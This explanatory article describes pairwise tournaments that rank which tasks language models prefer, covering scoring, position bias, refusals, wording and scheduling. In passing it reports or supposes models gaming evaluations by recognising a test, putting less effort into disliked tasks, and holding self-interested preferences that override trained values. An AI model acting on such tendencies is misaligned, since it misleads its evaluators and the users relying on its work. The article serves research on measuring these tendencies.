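# Pairwise tournaments for ranking the tasks that frontier language models prefer

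## What a task-preference tournament is

A task-preference tournament ranks a set of tasks by how a language model chooses between them. The experimenter shows the model two tasks, asks it to do whichever it prefers, records the pick, and repeats this with other pairs, usually thousands of times. The tasks are ordinary requests, such as writing a poem, fixing code, or explaining a blood test. The resulting ranking runs from the tasks the model picks most readily to those it avoids.

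In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, read a message offering two tasks: explaining how to build a low-cost water-filtration device, or developing an art installation about the sensory world of a non-human animal. The message, in Anthropic's standard wording, added that the choice was "entirely up to you". The model chose the art installation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model's announcement, reproduces some of the reasoning the model wrote before choosing, in which it called the filter "more useful" and the installation "genuinely captivating".

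One pick like this is weak evidence, because the model might choose differently on a second run or tend to pick whichever task is listed second. So the experimenter collects many. Anthropic put 3,600 tasks through 50 rounds, which comes to 90,000 comparisons if every task plays once a round. A scoring rule then turns the results into one number per task. Anthropic uses the Elo rating, which rises or falls after each comparison, and moves more when the result is surprising. Most pairs are never compared, since 3,600 tasks make about 6.5 million pairs. But if the installation nearly always beats the filter, and the filter nearly always beats a data-entry job, the ranking puts the installation above data entry even if the two were never compared. That inference assumes that the model's choices fit a single order, which should be tested.

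A task-preference tournament calculates scores much like leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, but it ranks tasks instead of models. On Chatbot Arena, people read two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Some other leaderboards use a judge model instead of people. In a task-preference tournament, one model makes all the choices between tasks, and a task's score doesn't measure how well the model performs it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) compute Elo scores for tasks from each model's choices and use Arena ratings as one measure of how capable each model is.

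### Preference in a thin sense

In this method, a model prefers task A to task B if it regularly picks A when it can choose either. "Preference" in this sense implies less than it does in everyday speech. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* when they write that models "reliably pick certain tasks and outputs over others". Wang and colleagues write of dispositions to choose and take no position on whether models have experiences.

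A consistent ranking of tasks doesn't establish that the model wants anything, because a model can choose consistently without wanting. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same pairwise technique to jokes and moral dilemmas, but also to the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. A model that consistently picks the more populous of two cities produces a ranking of cities, but that ranking isn't evidence that it likes large cities. A ranking of tasks could arise in a similar way, perhaps because the model picks whatever it has learned that a good assistant ought to pick.

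A ranking describes a model's preferences under a particular prompt, and a different prompt may produce a different ranking from the same network. Gilg and colleagues had a model choose between tasks as its usual helpful assistant, and again under an instruction to play an evil character. The two sets of task scores had a slight negative correlation (r = −0.146).

### Stated and revealed preferences

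Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which people show through their choices. One line of the prompt can determine which kind a tournament measures. If the model only has to name the task it would prefer, its answer is a stated preference, but if it then has to do the task, researchers count the choice as revealed because it has a consequence.

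In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on stated preferences. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Wang and colleagues require the model to write the letter of its choice on the first line and do the work underneath. For the longer jobs, which they took from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, they cut the reply off after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money. The model could not know this, so it chose as though it would have to do the whole job.

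Usage varies, however. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the stated preference is the answer to an abstract question about which of two values matters more, and the revealed preference is what the model chooses in a written dilemma where those values conflict. Nothing happens as a result of that choice. Wang and colleagues object on these grounds to a similar design by Gu, Wang and Han, who told models that they controlled a runaway trolley. A hypothetical question is still hypothetical when it has more detail. The stricter usage seems better for tasks, because the experimenter can easily make the choice real. Even then the consequence is slight, since the model writes one reply instead of another and the conversation ends. Whether the model has a stake in that depends on the question that the thin sense leaves open.

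### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely token; at 1.0, it draws in proportion to the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 70% and B 30%, at temperature 1.0 it will answer A about seven times in ten to exactly the same message. If the model reasons in writing before it chooses, its reasoning can differ on every run, and a random difference early on can change the letter it chooses.

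The wording of the question and the order of the two options also affect the model's answer, even though neither changes the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues therefore swap the order and record, for each pair, the share of answers that went to each option. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, did the same with GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, and 144 short teaching scenarios. He asked about every pair ten times, five times in each order, at temperature 1.0, for a total of 102,960 questions. Ten answers per pair are still a coarse measure, because a fair coin comes up heads seven or more times in ten throws about 17% of the time. In a related test on pairs of situations, not tasks, Anthropic asked each question 30 times with varied wordings and orders, and Claude Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer 8% of the time.

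### Order and distance

These shares carry more information than a bare list of winners. Take three tasks and two imaginary models, with 100 comparisons for each pair:

| Choice | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a poem over debugging a script | 55 | 95 |
| Debugging a script over alphabetising a list | 95 | 55 |
| Writing a poem over alphabetising a list | 96 | 96 |

Both models put the poem first, debugging second and alphabetising last. An ordinal ranking records only that order, so it is the same for both models. But Model X is nearly indifferent between the poem and debugging and avoids alphabetising, while Model Y strongly prefers the poem and hardly distinguishes the other two. One common way of converting the counts into scores gives the poem 3.1, debugging 2.9 and alphabetising 0 for Model X, and 3.1, 0.2 and 0 for Model Y.

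Such scores form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, so the differences between them are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to every score would not change any predicted choice. Alphabetising gets 0 only because some task has to, and the scores don't show whether the model would choose to do all three tasks or avoid all three if it could. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic gave zero a meaning by including opt-out options such as "Do nothing" among the tasks and measuring everything else from their average rating.

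The spacing depends on the model being inconsistent. If Model X had chosen the poem over debugging 100 times out of 100, and debugging over alphabetising 100 times out of 100, the counts would not show which gap is wider. Mazeika and colleagues state formally that a set of consistent preferences determines the numbers only up to changes that preserve their order. Estimating distances also requires a statistical model of how the inconsistency works. A wide gap means that the model picks one task over the other very reliably, but not necessarily that it cares much about the difference, just as a person can choose tea over coffee every morning and barely mind which they get.

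### Why researchers ask for choices and not scores

Comparing tasks in pairs takes many more queries than asking the model to score each one out of ten, since a hundred tasks need 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs. But scores tend to bunch at one end of the scale. Autenrieth reports an example with people, in which 23 experts rated 48 educational principles for importance from 1 to 9, and the median was 9 in seven of the eight areas. Ratings like these are of little use for ranking, whereas a forced choice between two principles that both got a 9 still produces an answer. Comparisons also don't require the model to keep a scale steady, which is difficult because it typically sees each question in a fresh conversation, with no memory of what earned a 7 last time. However, a comparison shows only which task the model chooses, not whether either one was welcome.

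### Where the method comes from

Psychologists first developed these methods to study human judgments. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which assumes that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, so the share of times one item beats another shows how far apart the two are. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model for paired comparisons in 1952. Most tournaments today use one of these two models or Elo.

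Mazeika and colleagues applied Thurstone's approach to language models in February 2025. They had 23 models choose among 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and argued that larger models' choices fit a consistent ordering better than smaller models' did. That May, the Claude Opus 4 system card reported an experiment that used tasks instead of outcomes. Anthropic generated tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact on the world, told the model to complete whichever of two tasks it preferred, and ran 75 rounds.

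By April 2026 Anthropic's task set had grown to 3,600 tasks, 3,170 of them modelled on real use of its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, again has a section on task preferences. Outside the company, Gilg and colleagues tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, on a pool of 6,000 tasks, and Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers.

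### What people use the rankings for

Anthropic runs its tournaments as part of its model welfare assessments. The rationale is that if a model has preferences in some fuller sense, and if frustrating them matters morally, then its developer ought to know which tasks it would rather not do. Whether either condition holds is an open question that a ranking cannot settle.

Comparing versions of a model requires much less, because it makes no difference whether the model wants anything. The developer runs the same tasks through the same procedure on an old model and a new one and looks for shifts in their choices, as Anthropic did with four Claude models in April 2026. A shift could still matter to customers because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model might steer conversations towards the tasks it favours or put less work into the others.

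Tournaments can also be used to search for unwanted goals. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the danger from an AI system depends on its inclinations as well as its abilities, and they want to catch bad inclinations early. Anthropic has a similar concern about self-interested preferences strong enough to override the values it trains into a model. A tournament can find such a preference only if the list contains a task that would expose it. A model might also recognise the test and pick whatever looks best. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a threat here than in most safety tests, because the model must do the task it picks and the "right" answer is far from obvious. That is fair for a choice between a short and a long list of metaphors, but when only one of the two tasks is harmful, any model can tell which pick will look good.

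### The steps of a tournament

Whatever its purpose, running a tournament and making sense of it involves the same sequence of work:

1. Choose the tasks, and decide whether to include an opt-out option.
2. Word the choice, including whether the model must carry out the task it picks.
3. Schedule the comparisons: which pairs to show, how often, and in which order.
4. Compute the ranking from the recorded choices.
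5. Test whether the choices fit a single ordering, and whether that ordering survives a change of wording.
6. Compare the ranking with other measures: ratings, the model's internal activations, and what the model does when a choice costs it something.

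## Choosing the tasks and wording the choice

A task's score depends on what else is in the pool. For example, summarising a meeting might win half its comparisons in a pool of 100 harmless tasks. If the pool also included 100 harmful requests that the model almost never picks, and tasks were paired at random, the summary would win about 75% of its comparisons, even though the model's preferences had not changed. The least popular harmless task would go from losing almost every comparison to winning about half.

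Elo ratings shift in the same way. Each point one task gains is a point another loses, so the average rating in the pool stays the same. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If the harmful tasks sit 400 points below the harmless ones, the harmless tasks average 200 points above the starting value when half the pool is harmful, but only 40 points above it when a tenth is. The gaps among the harmless tasks should stay the same, provided the model's choices fit a single scale. Gaps are therefore safer to carry over from one pool to another than ratings or win rates.

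Correlations also depend on which tasks are in the pool. Anthropic's reported correlation between ratings and harmlessness partly reflects its decision to give 430 of the 3,600 places in the pool to outlying topics, including harmful requests. Without harmful requests, harmlessness would hardly vary across the pool, so it could predict little of the variation in ratings.

### Where the tasks come from

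When tasks are based on real use, the ranking describes work the model actually gets. Wang and colleagues started from 537,360 questions from the question-and-answer website Quora. A language model labelled 40,000 of them by type, theme and effort, and a second pass removed the harmful and unanswerable ones. A person then went through the remaining 34,405 in random order until each of nine categories had 20 questions. Fewer than 1% of the labelled questions counted as high effort, so experimenters can learn little about hard tasks from a pool like this unless they add some.

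Real tasks also differ in many ways at once. A question about a relationship is more personal than one about a broken printer, and probably vaguer, so if a model avoids the first kind, it's hard to say why. Wang and colleagues concede that their category labels may only correlate with whatever drives the choices. Anthropic has the same problem with its task pool, where difficulty correlates at 0.83 with complexity and at 0.76 with novelty. A model that favours difficult tasks might be responding to any of the three.

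Invented tasks can isolate one property. To study tedium, Wang and colleagues used three mechanical jobs (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and three creative ones (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). Each comparison offered the same job in two sizes, such as sorting 20 words or 40. The researchers picked jobs in which each item takes about as much effort as the next, so that a longer list only added more of the same work. These tasks are narrow, though, and few people would ask a frontier model to write 160 Roman numerals.

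*Social Priors* (2026) mixes the two approaches in a pool of 60 core tasks. Thirty are creative tasks that people wrote for an existing dataset, and thirty are tedious ones built from templates. Each appears in several versions that differ only in who benefits: a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does it for its own interest, nobody will read it, or the model may choose freely. This isolates the effect of the beneficiary. The comparison between creative and tedious tasks is harder to interpret because only the creative tasks were written by people, so a model that simply favours natural prose would appear averse to tedium.

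Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem with the 20 "leisure" questions they added to the Quora set. They let models write whatever they liked, then had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, invent a Quora question that might have prompted each essay. Models might have chosen polished questions for their style alone, so the team told Llama to vary the length, grammar and capitalisation and to sound like a real person typing. The person who chose the real questions had rejected ungrammatical ones, so if anything the uneven grammar put the leisure questions at a disadvantage.

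A task's length can mean the length of its description or the amount of work it involves. Wang and colleagues suspect that long descriptions, like those in GDPval, make models more sensitive to which task comes first. Unless the experiment is about length, it seems best to keep descriptions roughly equal in length and record the expected amount of work separately.

Harmful requests serve as a check, because if a safety-trained model ranks them highly, either the model or the experiment has a problem. They can be a small share of the pool, since a model will almost always choose writing a poem over writing a bomb recipe, and that choice reveals little about either task. Reporting the ranking of harmless tasks both separately and within the full pool shows how much the harmful ones affect the results.

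Free-choice items such as "Do anything you like" are harder to interpret. A model that would use its freedom to write a poem may give the item about the same score as "write a poem", and that score wouldn't show whether it likes having the freedom. *Social Priors* comes closer to measuring that by offering the same task with and without some freedom.

### What an opt-out option adds

An opt-out option such as "Do nothing" gives the scores a meaningful zero. The model tends to choose tasks with positive scores over opting out, and to opt out rather than do tasks with negative scores.

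Any error in the opt-out option's score shifts every other score and can change some of their signs. An ordinary schedule gives "Do nothing" only as many comparisons as any other entry, so it makes sense to add more, or to average several opt-outs as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. "Do nothing" is also ambiguous. It might mean sending an empty reply, ending the conversation or waiting for instructions. A model trained to be helpful could avoid all of these even if it has little liking for the alternative, so a positive score is weak evidence that the model welcomes the task.

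Experimenters can instead add a third answer, "Neither", to every comparison. When the model chooses it, both tasks are placed below zero, but the model could choose it so often that few picks are left to rank. *Mind the Gap* uses a related design for moral dilemmas, in which a model can answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing an action. It leaves those answers out of its ranking and reports their rate separately. "Equal" and "Neither" shouldn't share a category, since a model could be indifferent between two tasks it would gladly do.

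### Wording the question

Asking the model only to name its choice takes little compute and produces no harmful text. Having it also carry out the task gives the choice a consequence. The two methods can give different results. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, independently assessed Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's summary of that work, the model's reports of which harmless tasks it preferred only weakly predicted which ones it chose to do. Having the model also do the task is the better design for supporting a claim about what it will do, though naming the choice may be enough for a quick comparison of two versions of a model.

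The wording of the question matters too. In the tedium experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote "Pick one task to complete", which assumes nothing about the model's inner life. For Quora they asked which question the model would "prefer to answer". "Which would you enjoy most?" assumes more. "Which is most helpful?" calls instead for a judgement about users' interests, which a model could make without favouring either task. When Anthropic tried several wordings on Mythos Preview, "most helpful" gave the ranking least like the standard one.

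Even paraphrasing the question can affect which items models choose. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two baby names, two fictional cities or two numbers. They had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. For each kind of item, they asked about 200 pairs in both orders with every version, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. They then measured how often the winner had some feature, such as starting with a vowel, under each version. In all 21 distributions they plotted, the versions differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

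Some of the differences between wordings have an obvious cause. "Which one would you put first?" made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, favour the name that came first alphabetically. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two" was also an occasional outlier, for no reason apparent from reading it. Commands tended to favour the option listed first more than questions did. The choice between two names is close to arbitrary, so wording probably affects it more than it would affect a choice between a poem and a spreadsheet. Still, a tournament that uses a single sentence can't distinguish a preference from an effect of that sentence's wording. Spreading the comparisons over perhaps five or ten paraphrases lets the experimenter check whether a preference depends on the wording, as long as someone reads the paraphrases first and removes any that change the question.

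### Free text or a forced answer

If the model may answer in free text, it can think aloud, hedge or refuse. The experimenter then needs a second model to classify each reply, and that classifier makes mistakes. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) warn in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that software can extract an A or a B from a hedged refusal.

Structured output avoids this because the software accepts only a valid option. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives each item a random identifier and requires a structured reply naming one of the two, so every comparison has a result. But if the model would have refused both tasks, the forced answer may be close to random, and the data won't show that the model would have refused.

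*Social Priors* uses a third method, which Gilg and colleagues had used before. It takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. One query then gives the exact share of each answer, which would otherwise take dozens of samples to estimate. The method needs those probabilities, which providers of closed models don't always give. It also captures the answer before the model has reasoned in writing.

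### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the question. A model might pick the first option 70% of the time, whatever it is. If an experimenter asks this model 100 times whether it would rather write a poem or debug a script, always with the poem first, the poem wins 70 times, which looks like a moderate preference worth 147 Elo points. If the experimenter asks another 100 times with the poem second, the poem wins 30 times. Over both orders, the poem wins 100 of 200 trials, which indicates no preference for either task.

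Position bias can be harder to see in a whole tournament. Suppose a model picks the first-listed task 70% of the time, whatever the tasks are, and the software always lists tasks in the order of the file that stores them. The first task in the file then beats every other task 70% of the time, the second beats every task except the first, and so on. The resulting ranking is perfectly consistent, but it only reproduces the order of the file.

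Asking in both orders removes the tilt, but the average alone doesn't show what the model was doing:

| The model's behaviour | Poem wins when listed first | Poem wins when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no position bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the first option 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers the poem four to one, no position bias | 80% | 80% | 80% |
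| Prefers the poem four to one, with the 70% bias | 90% | 63% | 77% |

The last row assumes that the odds from the preference and the bias multiply. A four-to-one preference for the poem becomes 9.3 to one when the poem comes first and 1.7 to one when it comes second. The average, 77%, ranks the tasks correctly but is slightly below the true preference of 80%. A strong bias makes the gap much larger. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B favours the first of two equally attractive GDPval tasks by 257 to one. With that bias, a four-to-one preference would average out at about 51%.

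One remedy for position bias is to list the two options in random order and estimate the bias as an extra term when computing the scores. This takes half as many queries as asking about each pair in both orders, but it cancels the bias across the tournament, not within each pair. The estimate has to come from the experiment it corrects, because the bias can change direction between task sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 Elo points on Quora questions and the first by 196 on GDPval tasks.

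*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that, in choices between options with different average payoffs and risks, position affects the model's choice mainly when the two options are nearly equal in value. If that holds for tasks, position effects will distort the crowded middle of a ranking more than the top and bottom.

Part of what looks like position bias may be a habit of answering "A". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a continuing dispute over which effect is larger. An experimenter can find out by swapping the letters while keeping the tasks in the same order. The distinction matters little for the ranking, because swapping the order of two tasks usually swaps their letters too. *GYROval* also reports that telling the model the order is random does not remove the bias, and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable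 remedy when the experimenter sees only the text of the reply.

Asking in both orders also catches ordinary errors. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) assumes that a model gives the wrong answer with probability ε in either order. The two answers are then both right with probability (1 − ε)², contradict each other with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and are both wrong with probability ε². If ε is 10%, asking once gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, while asking in both orders gives a wrong result 1% of the time and a tie 18% of the time. Preferences between tasks have no correct answer, so "wrong" has to mean a departure from the model's usual choice. Li then allowed the error rate to depend on whether the better text came first. The two rates were generally similar in six models comparing slogans, poems and other texts, so large position biases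 are not universal.

But when a model's answers tie across opposite orders, it may be indifferent, or it may be picking the same letter each time. Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 40 answers to each, 20 in each order. On one dilemma Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time, as a truly torn model would on average. They suggest counting the items on which a model's most common letter is the same in both orders. An indifferent model would do this on about 34% of items by chance, so only a clearly higher figure is evidence that a model favors a letter regardless of order. Opus 4.8 did it on 11 of 18 items and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18, while Claude Sonnet 5's 9 of 18 could be chance. Large tournaments rarely collect the repeated answers to the same pair that this check needs, but repeating a few hundred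 pairs would be enough.

### Reasoning before the answer

Models that reason before answering depend less on the position of the options. Among the 20 models Wang and colleagues tested, the average size of the position bias on GDPval was 101 Elo points for models that reasoned and 417 for those that didn't. The models without reasoning were also generally weaker, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

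Won and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 in three setups. It stuck to one letter on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client, 39% through the API without reasoning, and 22% through the API with reasoning enabled. Only the comparison between the two API results tests the effect of reasoning, and they differ by about three dilemmas out of 18.

Enabling reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned before only 127 of 720 answers. In a later run it reasoned before 150 of 717 answers to the Korean questions and 562 of 720 answers to English translations. The experimenter should record whether the model reasoned in each comparison. Leaving reasoning off is reasonable when the aim is to read token probabilities or when money is short, but the experimenter should then watch more closely for position bias.

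### Refusals

When both tasks are harmful, a model that can answer freely will often refuse to choose. Suppose that it compares a harassment request with a sabotage request 100 times. It refuses both 90 times, picks harassment 8 times and sabotage twice. The scores depend on what happens to the 90 refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Harassment | Sabotage | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | wins 80% of 10 | wins 20% of 10 | 241 |
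| Count a loss for both | wins 8% of 100 | wins 2% of 100 | not defined |
| Count half a win for each | 53% | 47% | 21 |
| Count a win for the opt-out option | −420 | −661 | 241 |

If a model is asked 100 times to choose between two tasks and rejects both 90 times, the refusals can be handled in several ways. Dropping them leaves ten unusual answers to determine the gap between the tasks, and readers of the ranking can't tell that the model usually rejected both. Counting each refusal as a loss for both tasks works for win rates, but Elo and the Bradley–Terry model need a winner. Counting it as half a win for each task treats refusal as indifference, so the two come out almost level. Counting it as a win for the opt-out option uses all 100 answers and puts both tasks far below zero. The gap between them still depends on ten picks, but it seldom matters much. This seems the best treatment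 when the pool has an opt-out option.

Counting a refusal as a win for "Do nothing" is right only if the model is refusing the tasks. Won and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, used through the plain API, refused to choose in 74 of 720 attempts (10.3%), although none of the 18 dilemmas involved anything harmful. It objected to the form of the question, replying that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. Three other Anthropic models never refused. Counting such replies as wins for "Do nothing" would record an objection to the question as a dislike of the tasks. The experimenter should sort refusals by the reason given and drop those aimed at the question. When the model must do the task it picks, it may also name the harmful task and then decline to carry it out. That ought to count as a refusal, since the model never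 accepted the work.

### The same tournament in two formats

A small independent experiment from March 2026 shows how much the response format can matter. It used twelve entries from the Claude Opus 4 system card. Five were tasks Opus 4 had most preferred, including a poem about a philosophical concept, a whimsical deep-sea creature and the water filter. Five were tasks it had least preferred, such as denying the Holocaust, synthesising an opioid and engineering a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

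The experimenter gave GPT-5 mini, from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of tasks, using five wordings of the choice. The models only had to choose a task, not do it. In one format, they replied in up to 1,000 tokens of free text, and a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, identified which option they had chosen, if any. In the other, structured output forced them to pick one. The experimenter then used a Bradley–Terry model to convert the choices into scores, with "Do nothing" fixed at zero.

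Each task's score had the same sign for both models and in both formats. This is a modest result, because the ten tasks came from the two extremes of another model's ranking and half of them were requests that any safety-trained assistant should reject. The sizes of the scores differed substantially between the models, and between formats for the same model. Refusals explain part of the difference between formats. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which left few comparisons and wide margins of error for those tasks. But for some tasks the error ranges from the two formats did not overlap, so the format itself probably changed the choices. The experimenter speculates that free text gave the models room to reason first, but the experiment can't confirm this because the formats differed in several ways.

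When asked to choose between Holocaust denial and a plan to indoctrinate students, Haiku 4.5 turned down both in a free-text reply and wrote that the requests were there to test whether it would cooperate. A forced answer would have been recorded as a preference for one of the two tasks.

The second part of the experiment tested whether scores add up. Each option was now a sequence of two tasks, and the models had to answer in structured output. If scores add, a poem that scores 2 followed by a water filter that scores 1 should score 3 together. The sequences' scores correlated imperfectly with these sums. A straight line fitted to GPT-5 mini's results underestimated the scores of the most disliked sequences and overestimated those of the more neutral ones. For Haiku 4.5, "Do nothing" scored below many single tasks but above sequences made from those same tasks. One explanation is that Haiku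 would do one such task but would rather stop than do two. If so, the extra length itself lowers a sequence's score, and a task's distance from zero depends on how much work the option contains.

### Who is asking

Adding a sentence about the person asking can change the answers more than changing the format does. Anthropic found this when it tested whether Claude models would trade helpfulness for changes to their own situation. Anthropic had interviewed Mythos Preview about its circumstances and collected the changes that the model suggested, such as being able to end a conversation. It then wrote scenarios in which the company made each change and paired them with scenarios in which Claude did some good. The model had to say which of the two situations it would prefer. The good that Claude did ranged upward from saving a user several hours of work, the lowest level of helpfulness, and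 refusing to write an insulting message, the lowest level of harmlessness.

Anthropic asked the models about the whole set under four framings. The neutral one asked for a preference. Another began by saying the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A third asked about preferences for future Claude models, and a fourth added a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. When the alternative was minor helpfulness, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the welfare change 47% of the time under the neutral framing, 80% when told the welfare team was asking, and 90% with the note about training. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 40%, 45% and 57%.

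The extra sentences may have let the models express a preference they already had, or they may have indicated which answer the questioner hoped for. The percentages fit both explanations. The order of the models was the same under every framing, so the test can support the claim that Opus 4.6 chooses these changes more readily than Sonnet 4.6. The 80% rate for Opus 4.6 applies only to the framing that produced it.

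In the same test, Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer 8% of the time across 30 versions of each question. Anthropic calls this share the flip rate, and it was below 24% for every model. A low flip rate does not rule out framing effects, because if all 30 versions mention the welfare team, a model can answer them all the same way and still answer differently when the team isn't mentioned.

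The result depends on the list of options here too. On average, five models chose the welfare change over minor helpfulness 88% of the time when the change was forming lasting relationships, but only 23% of the time when it was being able to end an interaction. The models chose the welfare changes over refusing to write an insult between 8% and 20% of the time.

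## Deciding which tasks to compare

A pool of n tasks contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Anthropic's 3,600 tasks form 6,478,200 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders would take almost 13 million queries. The 90,000 comparisons in its 50 Swiss rounds cover at most about 1.4% of the pairs. Anthropic has to infer the rest, and the reliability of those inferences depends partly on which pairs it asked about.

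### Round robin

In a round robin, every task meets every other task. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a public website, uses this schedule to rank prominent people, companies and countries by how models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between them. The same procedure would work for tasks:

1. List every pair.
2. Ask about each pair once in each order. The model gives a brief reason and then its pick.
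3. Drop refusals and replies that the software can't read.
4. Count the wins and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them.
5. Repeat all of this for each wording of the question. The dashboard has four wordings for people, three for companies and two for countries.

Asking about every pair of 100 tasks twice takes 9,900 queries per wording. When the model's two answers about a pair disagree, each task gets one win, and the published files label the pair a tie. The files also label refusals as ties, so anyone reusing the files has to check the separate answers to tell refusals from disagreements.

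Two answers are too few to reliably show which task in a pair a model prefers. If a model picks the poem over debugging 70% of the time regardless of order, the poem wins both comparisons 49% of the time, the tasks split them 42% of the time, and debugging wins both 9% of the time. Scores for individual tasks rest on more data, since in a pool of 100 each task's score draws on 198 answers. The main advantage of a round robin is that it tests every pair.

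### Swiss rounds

A round robin uses many of its queries on pairs whose result is nearly certain. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) approximates the information in a comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. That product is 0.25 when the items are evenly matched, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. By this measure, comparing evenly matched items gives about 25 times as much information as comparing items where one wins 99% of the time.

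Swiss rounds, which come from chess tournaments, therefore pair tasks with similar scores:

1. Pair the tasks at random and record the model's picks.
2. Sort the tasks by their scores so far, putting tied tasks in random order.
3. Go down the list and pair each task with the nearest one it has not yet met.
4. Ask about the new pairs and update the scores.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

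*SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for search engines that retrieve mathematics problems, uses this schedule with a language model as judge. For each of 1,000 query problems, the model compares 150 candidates in pairs and picks the more relevant problem in each pair. The paper reports that 20 rounds were enough, which is at most 1,500 comparisons per query, compared with 11,175 for a round robin.

Here are two rounds for eight tasks and an imaginary model. The model's usual favourite is inventing a language, but in round 1 it happens to pick the meeting summary.

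| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | beat debugging | beat blood test | 2 |
| Plan a week of meals | beat temperatures | beat summary | 2 |
| Explain a blood test | beat alphabetising | lost to poem | 1 |
| Summarise a meeting | beat language | lost to meals | 1 |
| Debug a script | lost to poem | beat alphabetising | 1 |
| Invent a language | lost to summary | beat temperatures | 1 |
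| Alphabetise a list | lost to blood test | lost to debugging | 0 |
| Convert temperatures | lost to meals | lost to language | 0 |

Round 2 paired the four winners from round 1 with each other, and the four losers with each other. Round 3 would pair the poem with the meal plan, alphabetising with temperatures, and the four tasks in the middle with each other, avoiding repeat pairings.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with known true values. Comparing all 4,950 pairs in a round robin gave estimates that correlated with the true values at about 0.96. Swiss rounds needed only 450 to 550 comparisons and were more accurate than the same number of randomly chosen pairs. A variant that chose pairs by p(1 − p) did better than the round robin in one test, possibly because the round robin was scored with win counts and Elo updates instead of a fitted model. For a second test, they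 report only that the variant used fewer than 2,500 pairs on average, so it may also save fewer comparisons than it first appears. Every simulated item had a single true value, which a real model's tasks might not.

A Swiss tournament saves fewer comparisons when the pool is small. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, reports that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round robin at about twice the efficiency. With nine entrants, for example, four rounds take 16 comparisons and a round robin takes 36. It is usually better to run the full round robin at that size.

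### Adaptive selection

An adaptive schedule refits the scores after each batch of answers and uses them to choose the next batch. Unlike in Swiss rounds, a task can appear several times in one batch or not at all. Mazeika and colleagues used the following procedure for their 500 outcomes:

1. Give every outcome the same number of randomly chosen opponents, ask about those pairs, and fit a Thurstonian model to the answers.
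2. List all the pairs that the model has not yet seen.
3. For each one, calculate the gap between the two estimated utilities, and add up how many comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.
4. Keep the pairs that are low on both measures. If too few qualify, loosen the thresholds.
5. Draw the next batch at random from those pairs, and fill any remaining places with random pairs.
6. Ask about the batch, refit the model and return to step 2.

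Step 4 prioritizes closely matched pairs of outcomes that have each appeared in few comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method predicts choices more accurately than random sampling with the same number of queries. Their procedure also has an optional last step, which fills in untested pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions and then refits the model. The filled-in pairs agree with the ranking by construction, so a tournament that uses this step should exclude them when measuring how consistent the choices were.

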